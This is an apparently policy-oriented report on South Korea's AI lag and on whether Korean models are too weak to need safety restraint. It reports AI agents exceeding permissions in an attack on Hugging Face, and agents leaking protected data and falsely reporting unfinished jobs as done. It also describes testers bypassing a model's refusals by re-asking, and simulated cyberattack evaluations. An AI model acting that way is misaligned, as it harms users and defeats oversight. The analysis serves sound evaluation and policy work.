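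Earlier editions took the list from Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable if it set a record on a recognised test, received more than a thousand citations, became widely used or is historically important. A model can qualify by setting a record in a specialised field without being close to the best general-purpose models.

The count measures how many notable models a country produced, not how good its best one is. A country that released five models, each a year behind the frontier, would rank above a country whose only model was the best in the world. Microsoft's study put France and the United Kingdom just one to two months further behind the frontier than South Korea, although each had only one notable model in 2025. Still, a higher count suggests that more teams could make the next advance, and that the country depends less on any one company.

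The numbers vary with the edition and the definition. In November 2026, 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*, cited the AI Index for 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 8 Korean, without explaining why these differ from the figures published in April. The government's February 2025 plan used a Stanford count from May 2024 that gave the United States 133 foundation models, China 55, and South Korea and Israel 10 each. South Korea is third in all three counts, tied with Israel in the oldest.

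Korean officials have used gaps and rankings for different purposes. Yoo cited the 1.3-year gap when he asked for "bold support" for AI. Digital Today (2026) reported that his successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded to the AI Index results by saying that national support was already working. Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the ministry, used both a ranking and a gap in the November speech that 안 covered. He said South Korea was third but still trailed the best models and needed more investment. These uses don't make the figures wrong, but an official's choice of figure is poor evidence of which one best describes the gap.

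### Fitting the figures together

Part of the difference between two years and nine to thirteen months could come from the direction of measurement. If both figures described the same models on the same date, a simple formula would connect them:

catch-up time = lag × (leader's past rate of improvement ÷ follower's future rate)

A follower that improves as fast as the leader did has a catch-up time equal to its lag. With a lag of 9.2 to 12.6 months, Korean models would have a catch-up time of 2.1 years, or about 25 months, only if they improved at 37% to 50% of the earlier American rate. The experts could have expected roughly that pace in 2024, when South Korea had far fewer chips than the American companies and the government had not yet started its competition.

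As a forecast for the best Korean model, however, 2.1 years was probably far too long. It implied that Korea would reach the American level of late 2024 in early 2027. Microsoft's study suggests that EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, already matched an American model from about January of that year, so one Korean developer would have reached roughly the late-2024 level in about seven months. The study's exam-style tests may have overstated the Korean model's ability, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference of a year and a half.

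It is more likely that the experts were judging much more than the best model. IITP's survey, for instance, rates basic research, applied research and commercialisation separately. It put South Korea at 88.0% of the American level in basic AI research and 88.6% in commercialisation, against 92.0% and 92.9% for China. A country can produce one excellent model and still be weak in much of this. Even among general-purpose models, the gap depends heavily on which one represents the country. In August 2026, K-EXAONE 2.0 was twice as far below the best American score as Motif 3 was.

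The test-based lag is therefore the relevant measure for the low-risk argument, since one capable model is enough to cause harm even if the rest of the field is weak. The competition argument depends on how long it would take to catch up. The official surveys estimate this, but only for AI in 2024 or earlier, and none of the newer figures replaces their estimate.

| Estimate | Date | Object | Method | Value | Question it can answer |
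|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IITP survey that Yoo quoted | Published in early 2024, describes 2022 | The field of AI | Expert survey | 1.3 years behind the United States | How long did experts think the field would need to reach the American level of that time? |
| Ministry's assessment | Reported in February 2026, describes 2024 | The field of AI | Papers, patents and expert survey | 80.6% of the American level, 2.1 years behind | How long did experts think the field would need to catch up, before the government's competition began? |
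| Microsoft's study | October 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 | Results on seven benchmarks | 5.9 months behind the best American model | How old was the frontier level that this model matched, probably at its release? |
| Shin's estimate | March 2026 | Published technology, mainly Chinese | One expert's judgement | About half a year | How quickly can Korean developers reproduce what others publish? |
| Stanford's AI Index | April 2026, covers 2025 | Notable models | Count | South Korea 5, China 30, United States 50 | How many notable models did each country produce? |
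| Look-up estimate from two indices | August 2026 | Motif 3 | Date when each leader first reached a similar score | 9 to 13 months behind the United States, 3 to 5 behind China | How far behind was the best Korean model that outsiders had tested? |

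## Is the gap closing or widening?

On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap between the best American and Korean models narrowed slightly during 2026. In January, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and the best Korean model scored 32, a gap of 19 points. By August, the top model, Claude Opus 5, led the best Korean model, Motif 3, by 16 points, according to *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Yet Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said in October that "the gap has widened" since April, when Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

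The three-point improvement is weak evidence that South Korea is catching up. The January and August scores may come from different versions of the index, and the two Korean scores belong to different companies. LG AI Research had the best Korean model in January, but that model's successor scored only 31 in August, so LG's distance from the top grew from 19 points to 32. The country came closer because a new team did much better than the established ones. The ministry then eliminated that team, and Ryu said it would get no special support, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The new team's score is probably genuine. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked for signs that the teams had tuned their models to its tests and found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

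Ryu gave no measurement for his claim, which he made while explaining why the government wanted 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a new project. He may have been thinking of abilities that the index barely covers. Mythos alarmed Korean officials because it could find old security flaws in software by itself. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly in October that models at the level of the current competition could hardly match it, according to 이 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가"*.

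### Chips, investment and model size

The United States and China put far more into AI than South Korea does. The figures in the table come from Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*.

| | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power, 2024 | About 75% | About 15% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
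| Very large AI models released, 2020–2024 | 128 | 95 | 14 |

Private AI investment in South Korea in 2024 was 1.2% of the American total and 14% of the Chinese total. Some people in the Korean debate put the share of the American total at under 1%, which is slightly too low for 2024 but could be right for a later year if American investment has grown faster than Korean investment. These figures exclude state spending, which is about to matter a great deal in South Korea. The 4.7 trillion won for the new project is more than two and a half times what private investors put into Korean AI in 2024.

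In 2023 South Korea had only about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the processors that developers use to train large models, according to Asia Business Daily. Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Bae promised 50,000 GPUs ahead of the original 2028 deadline and 200,000 by 2030, counting both public and private purchases in the 2030 figure. By mid-2026 the 2030 target had risen to 260,000, according to Asia Business Daily.

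By October 2026 the government had bought or ordered about 29,000 GPUs, as 조 (2026) reports in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*. That is 58% of the 50,000 target, but only about 15% of the 200,000 and 11% of the 260,000. Private purchases bring the country closer to the larger targets, but it is hard to tell by how much. In its AI action plan of February 2026, the government instructed the ministry to survey the country's GPUs by mid-year, which suggests that officials did not have a reliable total.

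A national total is also a poor guide to how large a model anyone can train. A developer needs thousands of chips working together for months, and the government divides its chips among many users. The three teams still in the state competition have about 1,000 each, so together they are using roughly a tenth of the 29,000.

The shortage limits the size of Korean models, because larger models take more computing power to train and run. Choi Byung-ho estimates that the best American models have more than 10 trillion parameters and Korean ones under 1 trillion. He is right about the Korean models, the largest of which, K-EXAONE 2.0, has 750 billion. The American figure is a guess, since the companies don't publish the size of their best models. Bae told lawmakers on 23 October that the models in the current competition have 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters and that the new project would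 aim for 2 trillion to about 10 trillion, according to *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"* (이, 2026). If Choi is right, even the largest model Bae described would be smaller than the best American models are now.

But Motif 3 has beaten much larger Korean models, and Bae told the same hearing that resources alone are not enough to produce a model like Mythos.

### Researchers

One reason is that a country cannot quickly recruit experienced people, even with more money. Stanford FSI's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* reports that South Korea ranked 31st in an international talent ranking, down seven places in two years. It ranked 55th for attracting talent and 37th for retaining it. The ranking covers skilled people in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

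The government has had trouble hiring AI specialists. A new unit that builds public AI services advertised 26 specialist posts and filled seven. It chose 11 people but lost four before they started. Low pay explains much of the shortfall. The normal salary ceiling for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won, while AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned 107 million on average and some at large companies earned about 200 million. *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (서, 2026) quotes an industry source who said that private companies were also severely short of AI developers.

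The government is offering far more for the new frontier project. It has set aside 25 billion won to attract 20 leading researchers from abroad, or about $930,000 each. Twenty people could make a real difference, given that Motif built the best Korean model with fewer than 30. But they could also leave, and South Korea's low ranking for retention makes that a serious risk.

### From 1,000 chips a team to 10,000 chips for one model

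The sovereign foundation model project was small from the start. Chang puts its budget at about 530 billion won ($390 million) up to 2027. In the first half of 2026 each team had 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs, and the three remaining teams now have about 1,000 each. Renting them for six months costs roughly 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in total.

The target was much more ambitious than the budget. It was 95% of the performance of the best model released in the previous six months, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*. On Artificial Analysis's index, that would have meant about 60 points in August, 13 more than Motif 3 scored.

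Bae first proposed a separate frontier project in July 2026, at a cost of more than 3.5 trillion won. In his September post against slowing down, he promised to go ahead with it. The 2027 budget proposal raised the sum to about 4.7 trillion won, almost nine times the older project's whole budget. It included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

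The government plans to invest the money as equity so that the public can share in any returns, and the companies must match it with private funding, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The ministry first considered giving the work to the two winners of the current competition. Bae said it chose an open tender because a jump from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, calculated that private investors would add 11 trillion won to the state's 5 trillion, but Bae replied that the ministry had not settled the structure. Even the full 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, would be a ninth of what private investors spent on American AI in 2024.

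Park's party promised in November to cut the project's funding heavily (송, 2026, *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능…104조 미래대응기금 전액 국채 상환해야"*), but it does not seem to have succeeded. The budget that the National Assembly passed on 2 December gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry had asked for 4.675 trillion for these within the project. Segye Ilbo reports that the ministry's total budget grew slightly in parliament, although neither newspaper lists the project by name.

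The ministry could choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and wants work to begin in March, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). The project aims to come close to the best Chinese models. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K3 stood at about 157 in July 2026, and the best Chinese score had been rising by about 12 points a year. At that rate it would reach 177 by March 2028, a year after the project starts. To match that from Motif 3's estimated 150, a Korean model would have to gain 27 points in 20 months, or about 16 a year, which is a third faster than the Chinese rate.

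### What a follower can copy

A follower can improve faster than a leader for a while because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. The easiest way to use others' discoveries is to adopt an open-weight model, as many Korean companies do. Bae said in July that the Korean public used American AI services while industry used Chinese open-weight models, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속"*. Adopting open-weight models helps the companies that use AI more than it helps Korean model developers, and the rules of the state competition exclude models that keep foreign weights.

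Published methods are more useful to those developers. When a Chinese laboratory describes how it arranged a model's components or trained the model to reason, a Korean team can apply the method to its own model without repeating most of the failed experiments behind it. Kimi K3 encouraged Bae, who said it had challenged frontier models at low cost.

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. This works even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the developer needs only the answers. The student learns to solve many problems without the expensive human examples or long trial and error it would otherwise have needed. In September Bae listed the disagreement over distillation among the issues that South Korea must take seriously.

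All three ways of copying depend on something a leader has already made. A student model has no better answers to imitate than its teacher's, and a laboratory usually describes a method only after using it. A follower can still overtake the leader if it combines what it copies with enough ideas from its own research.

A simple model shows how this limits catching up:

change in the gap per year = leader's gain − follower's own gain − (copying rate × gap)

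The follower's own gain is what it would achieve without copying. The copying rate is the fraction of the gap it can close each year by copying. Copying helps less as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's scale, as the frontier has done since September 2024. Suppose also that the follower gains 6 points a year from its own research and closes half the gap each year by copying. These last two numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for South Korea. The gap then settles where copying makes up the remaining 8 points a year:

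(14 − 6) ÷ 0.5 = 16 points

A follower that starts 40 points behind would catch up quickly at first, then remain about 16 points behind the leader. More copying would make the final gap smaller but would not close it as long as the follower's own research lags. The February action plan similarly argues that a catch-up strategy has limits against the technology, capital and markets of the United States and China. It proposes that South Korea seek a lead in physical AI (robots and other machines), where it can build on its manufacturing. It also proposes a national institute for research on superintelligence, to open by the end of 2026.

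### What could let the leaders pull away

Recursive self-improvement, which worries Amodei, is also the main reason to think the gap could widen. A company with a better model can use it to write software, run experiments and analyse results faster. It then gets its next model sooner, which speeds up research again. A company with a weaker model gets less help, so it could fall further behind with each round. Bae drew this conclusion at his anniversary press conference, saying that once AGI arrives, "the difference in speed will become exponential", and that South Korea therefore had to pursue frontier models.

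Exponential progress does not by itself lengthen the lag. If capability doubles every year in both countries and the follower is twelve months behind, the follower always has half the leader's capability. The absolute difference doubles every year, but the lag stays at twelve months. The lag grows only if the leader starts progressing faster than the follower.

Whether that happens depends partly on who can use the best models. As long as American companies sell access to them, Korean developers can also use them to write code and plan experiments. This speeds up Korean work too, though less than American work, because Korean developers have fewer chips on which to run experiments and because American companies can use a new model internally before releasing it.

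Restrictions on access would take that away. In June 2026 the US government put an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jeong-woo, who coordinates national AI strategy as standing vice chairman of the presidential council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). Ryu had made a similar point that month (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). Bae expects governments to control frontier models almost as they control nuclear weapons. In July he asked whether Koreans could keep using foreign AI if the service suddenly stopped or its price rose twentyfold or a hundredfold.

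Korean developers cannot use a restricted model as a research tool or distill it into their own models. They could still learn from Chinese open-weight models, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing them too. Restrictions could help Korean developers find customers, but this would improve their models only if they spent the extra income on research.

Bae had already called for a Korean answer to Mythos before the June export control. At a meeting on 13 May, he complained that people kept asking whether South Korea would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity partnership, when they should be asking whether the country could build a model on the level of Mythos (Asia Business Daily, *Baek Gung-hoon*, a translation that misspells his name). He also told reporters that the government was trying to join the partnership. That is sensible, since joining could give South Korea some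 protection long before a Korean equivalent of Mythos exists.

At the same meeting, Shin Jin-woo of KAIST said he thought South Korea had the industrial skill, talent and political support to become the world leader in AI. He expected that with concentrated investment it would be discussing its own model like Mythos in two to three years. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so a Korean counterpart in 2028 or 2029 would come two to three years later, at least twice the lag that tests suggest for the best Korean model today. Even under Shin's optimistic forecast, the gap at the very top could widen.

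Shin also warned that South Korea has five years to act on its gap with China. The number appears in the headline of his interview in The Star, but he doesn't explain it in the text. He said the gap could become harder to close because China is learning from early use of its technology and has coordinated its investment in people, data and computing power. In South Korea, he said, few companies could bear years of losses without government support.

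If Shin is right about the value of use, the popularity of Chinese models in Korean industry is a problem for Korean developers, who learn little from customers running someone else's model. Bae wrote in a Facebook post on 30 September that the competition should now aim for models that people choose at work, rather than a few more points on benchmarks. The government is also about to give Korean models many users. In December 2026 it plans to offer all 51 million residents a free, unlimited chatbot running on domestic models, according to Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for the service, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs, twice as many as each team in the competition has for developing its model.

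### When the gap narrows, holds or grows

The copying model gives a rough idea of how much each of these changes could matter. The table starts from a gap of 17 points, about the distance between Motif 3's estimated score and GPT-6 Astra's in September.

| Case | Leader's gain per year | Follower's own gain per year | Copying rate | What happens to a 17-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions, as assumed above | 14 | 6 | 0.5 | Holds at about 16 points |
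| Stronger Korean research | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | Narrows towards 8 points |
| Leaders speed up and the follower does not | 28 | 6 | 0.5 | Grows towards 44 points |
| Nothing left to copy | 14 | 6 | 0 | Grows by 8 points every year |

For the gap to narrow, Korean developers have to improve their own research while they can still learn from others. The frontier project could achieve this if it starts on time, gives one capable team the use of its chips and keeps the researchers it hires. Frequent changes of plan would make this harder. Segye Ilbo reports that the ministry said its support for the two winners of the current competition might change, then said it would not, and that participating companies complained about bearing the risk.

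The gap will probably stay roughly the same if South Korea adds chips at about the rate the leaders do and Chinese developers keep publishing strong models. South Korea could then remain third in the world for years without getting much closer to the United States or China.

The gap will grow if AI speeds up research mainly inside the companies that own the best models, or if those companies and their governments stop others from using the models. South Korea can do little about either. 10,000 more chips would help it run its own experiments, but they could not replace access to the models and methods of the United States and China, which together had about 90% of the world's AI computing power in 2024.

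## Are Korean models too weak to need restraint?

Korean models are probably still too weak to carry out a long cyberattack without human help. But one could become strong enough in 2027, and the South Korean government is trying to build a model that finds security flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos does. Some other harms don't require a model near the frontier.

### The low-risk argument

Two Korea University professors made the argument on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay. Lee Seong-yeob said that Korean models had not reached the level that worried the foreign companies, so he expected little effect on their development. Choi Byung-ho saw the dispute as being about alignment, the work of making an AI act as people intend. He wanted Korean researchers to study alignment, but said that current Korean models could not escape control and seize or destroy anything,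 안 reports.

Neither man said that Korean AI was harmless. Their argument is strongest for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If a developer held back before its agents could carry out such an attack, it would give up progress to prevent an accident that cannot happen yet. Holding back would barely hinder criminals either, since they can download stronger Chinese models.

The argument has three premises: that a model's danger depends on its capability, that Korean models are below the dangerous level, and that they will stay below it long enough for people to prepare.

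### Does danger depend on capability?

A column in OhmyNews attributes most of the present danger to how much autonomy people give an agent, which systems they connect it to, and what they let it do there, rather than to improvements in the model itself. By that reasoning, a mediocre Korean model that can make payments for a company could do more damage than an excellent one that only answers questions.

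Kim Myung-joo, head of the state-run Korea AI Safety Institute, which tests models, has a similar worry. He told ZDNet Korea in November that an AI agent can delete files or spend money by mistake, and that the victims may be people who never used AI. He wants a person to approve any action that is hard to undo.

His institute and its Singaporean counterpart have tested how agents handle sensitive data. Agents following ordinary instructions sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed data they should have protected, and some reported a job as finished when they had not run the necessary tools. Agents that did the work well did not reliably protect the data, according to ZDNet Korea. The two institutes did not name the models, so the results don't show how Korean ones compare.

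Permissions only partly explain the Hugging Face attack, though. OpenAI's agents exceeded their permissions, and less capable agents with the same tools would probably have failed. The premise therefore holds for attacks of that kind, but not for everyday accidents, where a weak model can be more dangerous because it makes more mistakes. Slower training would do little to prevent those accidents, but limits on what agents may do would help.

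### Are Korean models below the dangerous level?

There is no agreed level at which a model becomes dangerous, but a test from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives a clear marker. The model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

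The first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which finished once (CAISI 2026).

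| Model | Country | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Successful attempts, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | United States | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The test is easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. The model starts with access to the network, the network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, which is far short of the swarm attack that Amodei feared.

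These comparisons cover American and Chinese models, so Korean models' hacking skill has to be estimated from their general scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Motif 3 scores a little below GLM-5.2 and well below Kimi K3. If its hacking skill matches its general ability, it would get no further than GLM-5.2, which got about a third of the way through the attack. The models still in the state competition would probably do worse.

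Even Kimi K3 is far behind the best American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 cases on average, according to CAISI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also suggested that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the exploit results fit his view.

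Choi's statement about current Korean models is therefore plausible, at least for autonomous attacks. Direct test results would be better evidence than comparing general scores.

### How long will they stay below it?

A lag gives a rough date for when a Korean model might finish the British test. The calculation assumes that the Korean model will do so as long after Mythos Preview as Korean models are behind in general:

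April 2026 + lag = expected date

| Source of the figure | Delay | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's study of 2025, rounded | 6 months | October 2026 |
| Test indices, August 2026 | 9 to 13 months | January to May 2027 |
| The ministry's assessment for 2024 | 2.1 years | May 2028 |

The estimated date varies by 19 months depending on which figure is used. October 2026 was probably too early, because even Kimi K3, a stronger model than Motif 3, had finished only once. May 2028 is probably too late, because the ministry's figure describes the whole field rather than the best model. January to May 2027 is the most reasonable of the three estimates, but a Korean developer would need longer if it improved more slowly than the American ones did.

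The Chinese results point to a similar period. Kimi K3 finished the attack in July 2026, and the best Korean model was three to seven months behind the best Chinese ones. Adding that delay gives a date between October 2026 and February 2027. But this estimate is for one success in ten attempts, a lower standard than Mythos Preview's three.

#### Why cyber skills may follow a different timetable

All these dates assume that a model is as far behind in hacking as it is in general, which is often untrue. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions, and also tested them on its simulated networks.

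GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in short hacking tasks than in general ability. On the short tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In general ability, it was about seven months behind at release, based on its score on Epoch's scale. On the long simulated attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a model released seven months before it.

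UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The frontier was already moving fast before that jump. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

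A country can also aim for cyber skills directly. Hong Jin-bae argued in a Money Today column that in security, well-chosen specialisation can matter more than a model's size. He imagined a team of agents in which one analyses network traffic and another checks whether a flaw is exploitable. Researchers at Soongsil University have built a broadly similar system, called mneme, in which several agents look for vulnerabilities. *숭실대 AI안전성연구센터 "MS와 버금 세계적 보안AI 개발* (방, 2026) reports that mneme is on the public leaderboard of CyberGym, an international test of cybersecurity AI. The ranking measures the whole system, so it is weak evidence of any Korean model's general ability. But it weakens Choi's comparison of parameter counts as evidence that Koreans cannot build anything dangerous.

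South Korea's own policy makes it harder to argue that its models are too weak to need restraint. The government is adding security material to a domestic model's training data to create a Korean rival to Mythos. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon expected a version with these skills by the end of 2026, according to SoylentNews (2026). LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company, also plans a "Mythos-class" security model. Its head of security business, Jeon Eun-sook, said that repeated export controls made reliance on foreign models risky, according to 남 (2026), in *해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*.

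These plans may fall short, as Bae's doubts about the current competition's models suggest. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University has asked the planners to decide whether they want to use the sovereign models or build a world-class cybersecurity AI, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The government cannot count on Korean models staying below Mythos's level while it is trying to reach that level.

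The delay does give defenders some benefit. By the time a Korean model can do what Mythos Preview did in April 2026, companies will have had months to repair their systems with better models, so a capability that was dangerous when new could do less harm. Companies with access to the strongest models benefit most. Financial News reported that the June export control alarmed Korean security firms that depended on foreign AI.

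### Harms that a lag does not prevent

In February 2026 an unidentified hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican federal agencies. The hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including about 195 million taxpayer records, according to South Korea's National Intelligence Service, cited in the newspaper 아시아투데이. The models helped the hacker find weaknesses, write scripts to exploit them and automate the theft.

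That was two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Motif 3 roughly matches the best American models of late 2025, so the hacker's tools may have been little better than the best Korean model is now. In Mexico, a person chose the target and used the models to work faster. The models did not escape anyone's control, so Choi's assurance that Korean models cannot break free does not cover this kind of misuse.

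Misuse is harder to stop once a model's weights are public, and Korean developers have published the weights of several of their best models, including Motif 3. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI explains that a developer that publishes them permanently loses those options, because anyone can keep a copy and run it on a private computer.

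A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider what other people might later be able to do with the model. Users can train it further, build better tools around it, or let it work for longer. In the British tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expected more progress beyond that. Its tests of Chinese models probably understated their abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

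Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but once the weights are published, other people can often undo that training. The British testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It occasionally refused a task, but they got round the refusal by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. The strongest American models were tested with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on, so a criminal can get more help from a weaker model that complies.

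UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model, although the extra attempts would not help if the cheaper model always got stuck at the same step.

For now, a new Korean release probably adds little to these risks. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, so a criminal can already get a better open-weight model than Motif 3. A Korean model might still be more useful for some purposes, such as writing convincing fraudulent messages in Korean. Korean releases could also add more risk if Korean developers overtake Chinese ones or if Chinese companies stop publishing their weights.

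Foreign models used inside South Korea or against it are a separate problem. In April 2026 the science ministry held emergency meetings about Mythos, a foreign model, with telecoms and internet companies, and then with the security chiefs of 40 large companies. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the financial regulator called in banks and insurers because it was concerned that an attack on one weak point could spread through the payment network. South Korea's lag does not protect it from foreign models, and neither would slowing its own developers, so it needs better defences either way.

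### What have safety tests of Korean models found?

The Korea AI Safety Institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models from January 2025 to April 2026, but its public list gave only the models' names and the subjects of the tests, according to ZDNet Korea. The institute's work covers cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. It has also evaluated models from the sovereign foundation model project. The institute may therefore already have better evidence on the low-risk argument than the estimates above provide.

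People in the industry suspected that the institute kept results private partly because publishing them would expose the gap between Korean and foreign models. Kim Myung-joo said in June that the institute would publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company objected.

The main exception to the earlier secrecy was Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. It scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models were from 2024, and Kakao's model has 9.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of Motif 3's total.

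In August 2026 Kakao published results for two even smaller models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that Kakao tested the models itself, on a platform it had built, for harmfulness and bias, among other things. Both models scored 0.70. Google's comparable models scored slightly lower, at 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's scored 0.58 and 0.62, according to Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*.

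Other researchers have built tests for Korean conditions. The telecoms company KT and Korea University made KSAFE-MM, a set of 14,135 samples that combine text and images, and used it to test 12 models, including Naver's HyperCLOVA X. According to 아시아투데이's *KT, 한국사회에 맞는 AI 안정성 평가 기준 개발*, one part adapts worldwide risks to a Korean setting, another covers local subjects such as rental deposit fraud and the Dokdo territorial dispute, and an automated process generates attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Such tests are useful because, as Kim Myung-joo pointed out, the same model can behave differently in Korean and English.

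LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 ranked ninth in the world on an Artificial Analysis measure of how well models avoid inventing answers, and experts in the government's August evaluation praised its management of AI risks, according to OhmyNews.

These results mostly measure whether a model gives harmful, biased or false answers, but the low-risk argument depends on what a model is able to do. A small model may score well because it refuses harmful requests, yet a larger one that refuses just as often could carry out an attack once someone has removed its safeguards. The British tests come closer to measuring this ability. To settle the question, testers would have to run the strongest Korean models through a similar attack and publish how far the models got.

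### A trigger for later restraint

Supporters of the low-risk argument can reply that restraint now would address a danger that is not yet present. This is a good reply to a demand that Korean developers slow down immediately, because slower training in South Korea would not make foreign models less dangerous or prevent accidents with the agents already in use. But it does not justify refusing to decide in advance when restraint should begin.

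Some people who doubt the value of a slowdown already accept part of this. Kang Ba-rom of Selectstar, a company that tests AI, told 안 that testing should become more demanding as models improve. Kim Myung-joo thinks safety results should determine whether a company can release a model or must restrict its dangerous functions.

The government and developers could agree on a trigger, meaning a test result that would oblige a developer to take specified steps. If Korean models are too weak to need restraint, they will not reach the trigger and their developers lose little. If they become dangerous, the obligation is already in place before any company has a finished model it is eager to sell. Both sides could accept this without first agreeing how far behind South Korea is.

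The trigger should depend on tested abilities, because the number of months a model trails the frontier is a poor guide to its hacking skill. The AI Basic Act, South Korea's main AI law, bases its threshold on the computing power used in training, but Motif 3 has shown that a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. For cyberattacks, a suitable trigger might be one success in ten attempts at the British simulation or an equivalent, with safeguards removed. Kimi K3 would have reached it in July, but GLM-5.2 would not have.

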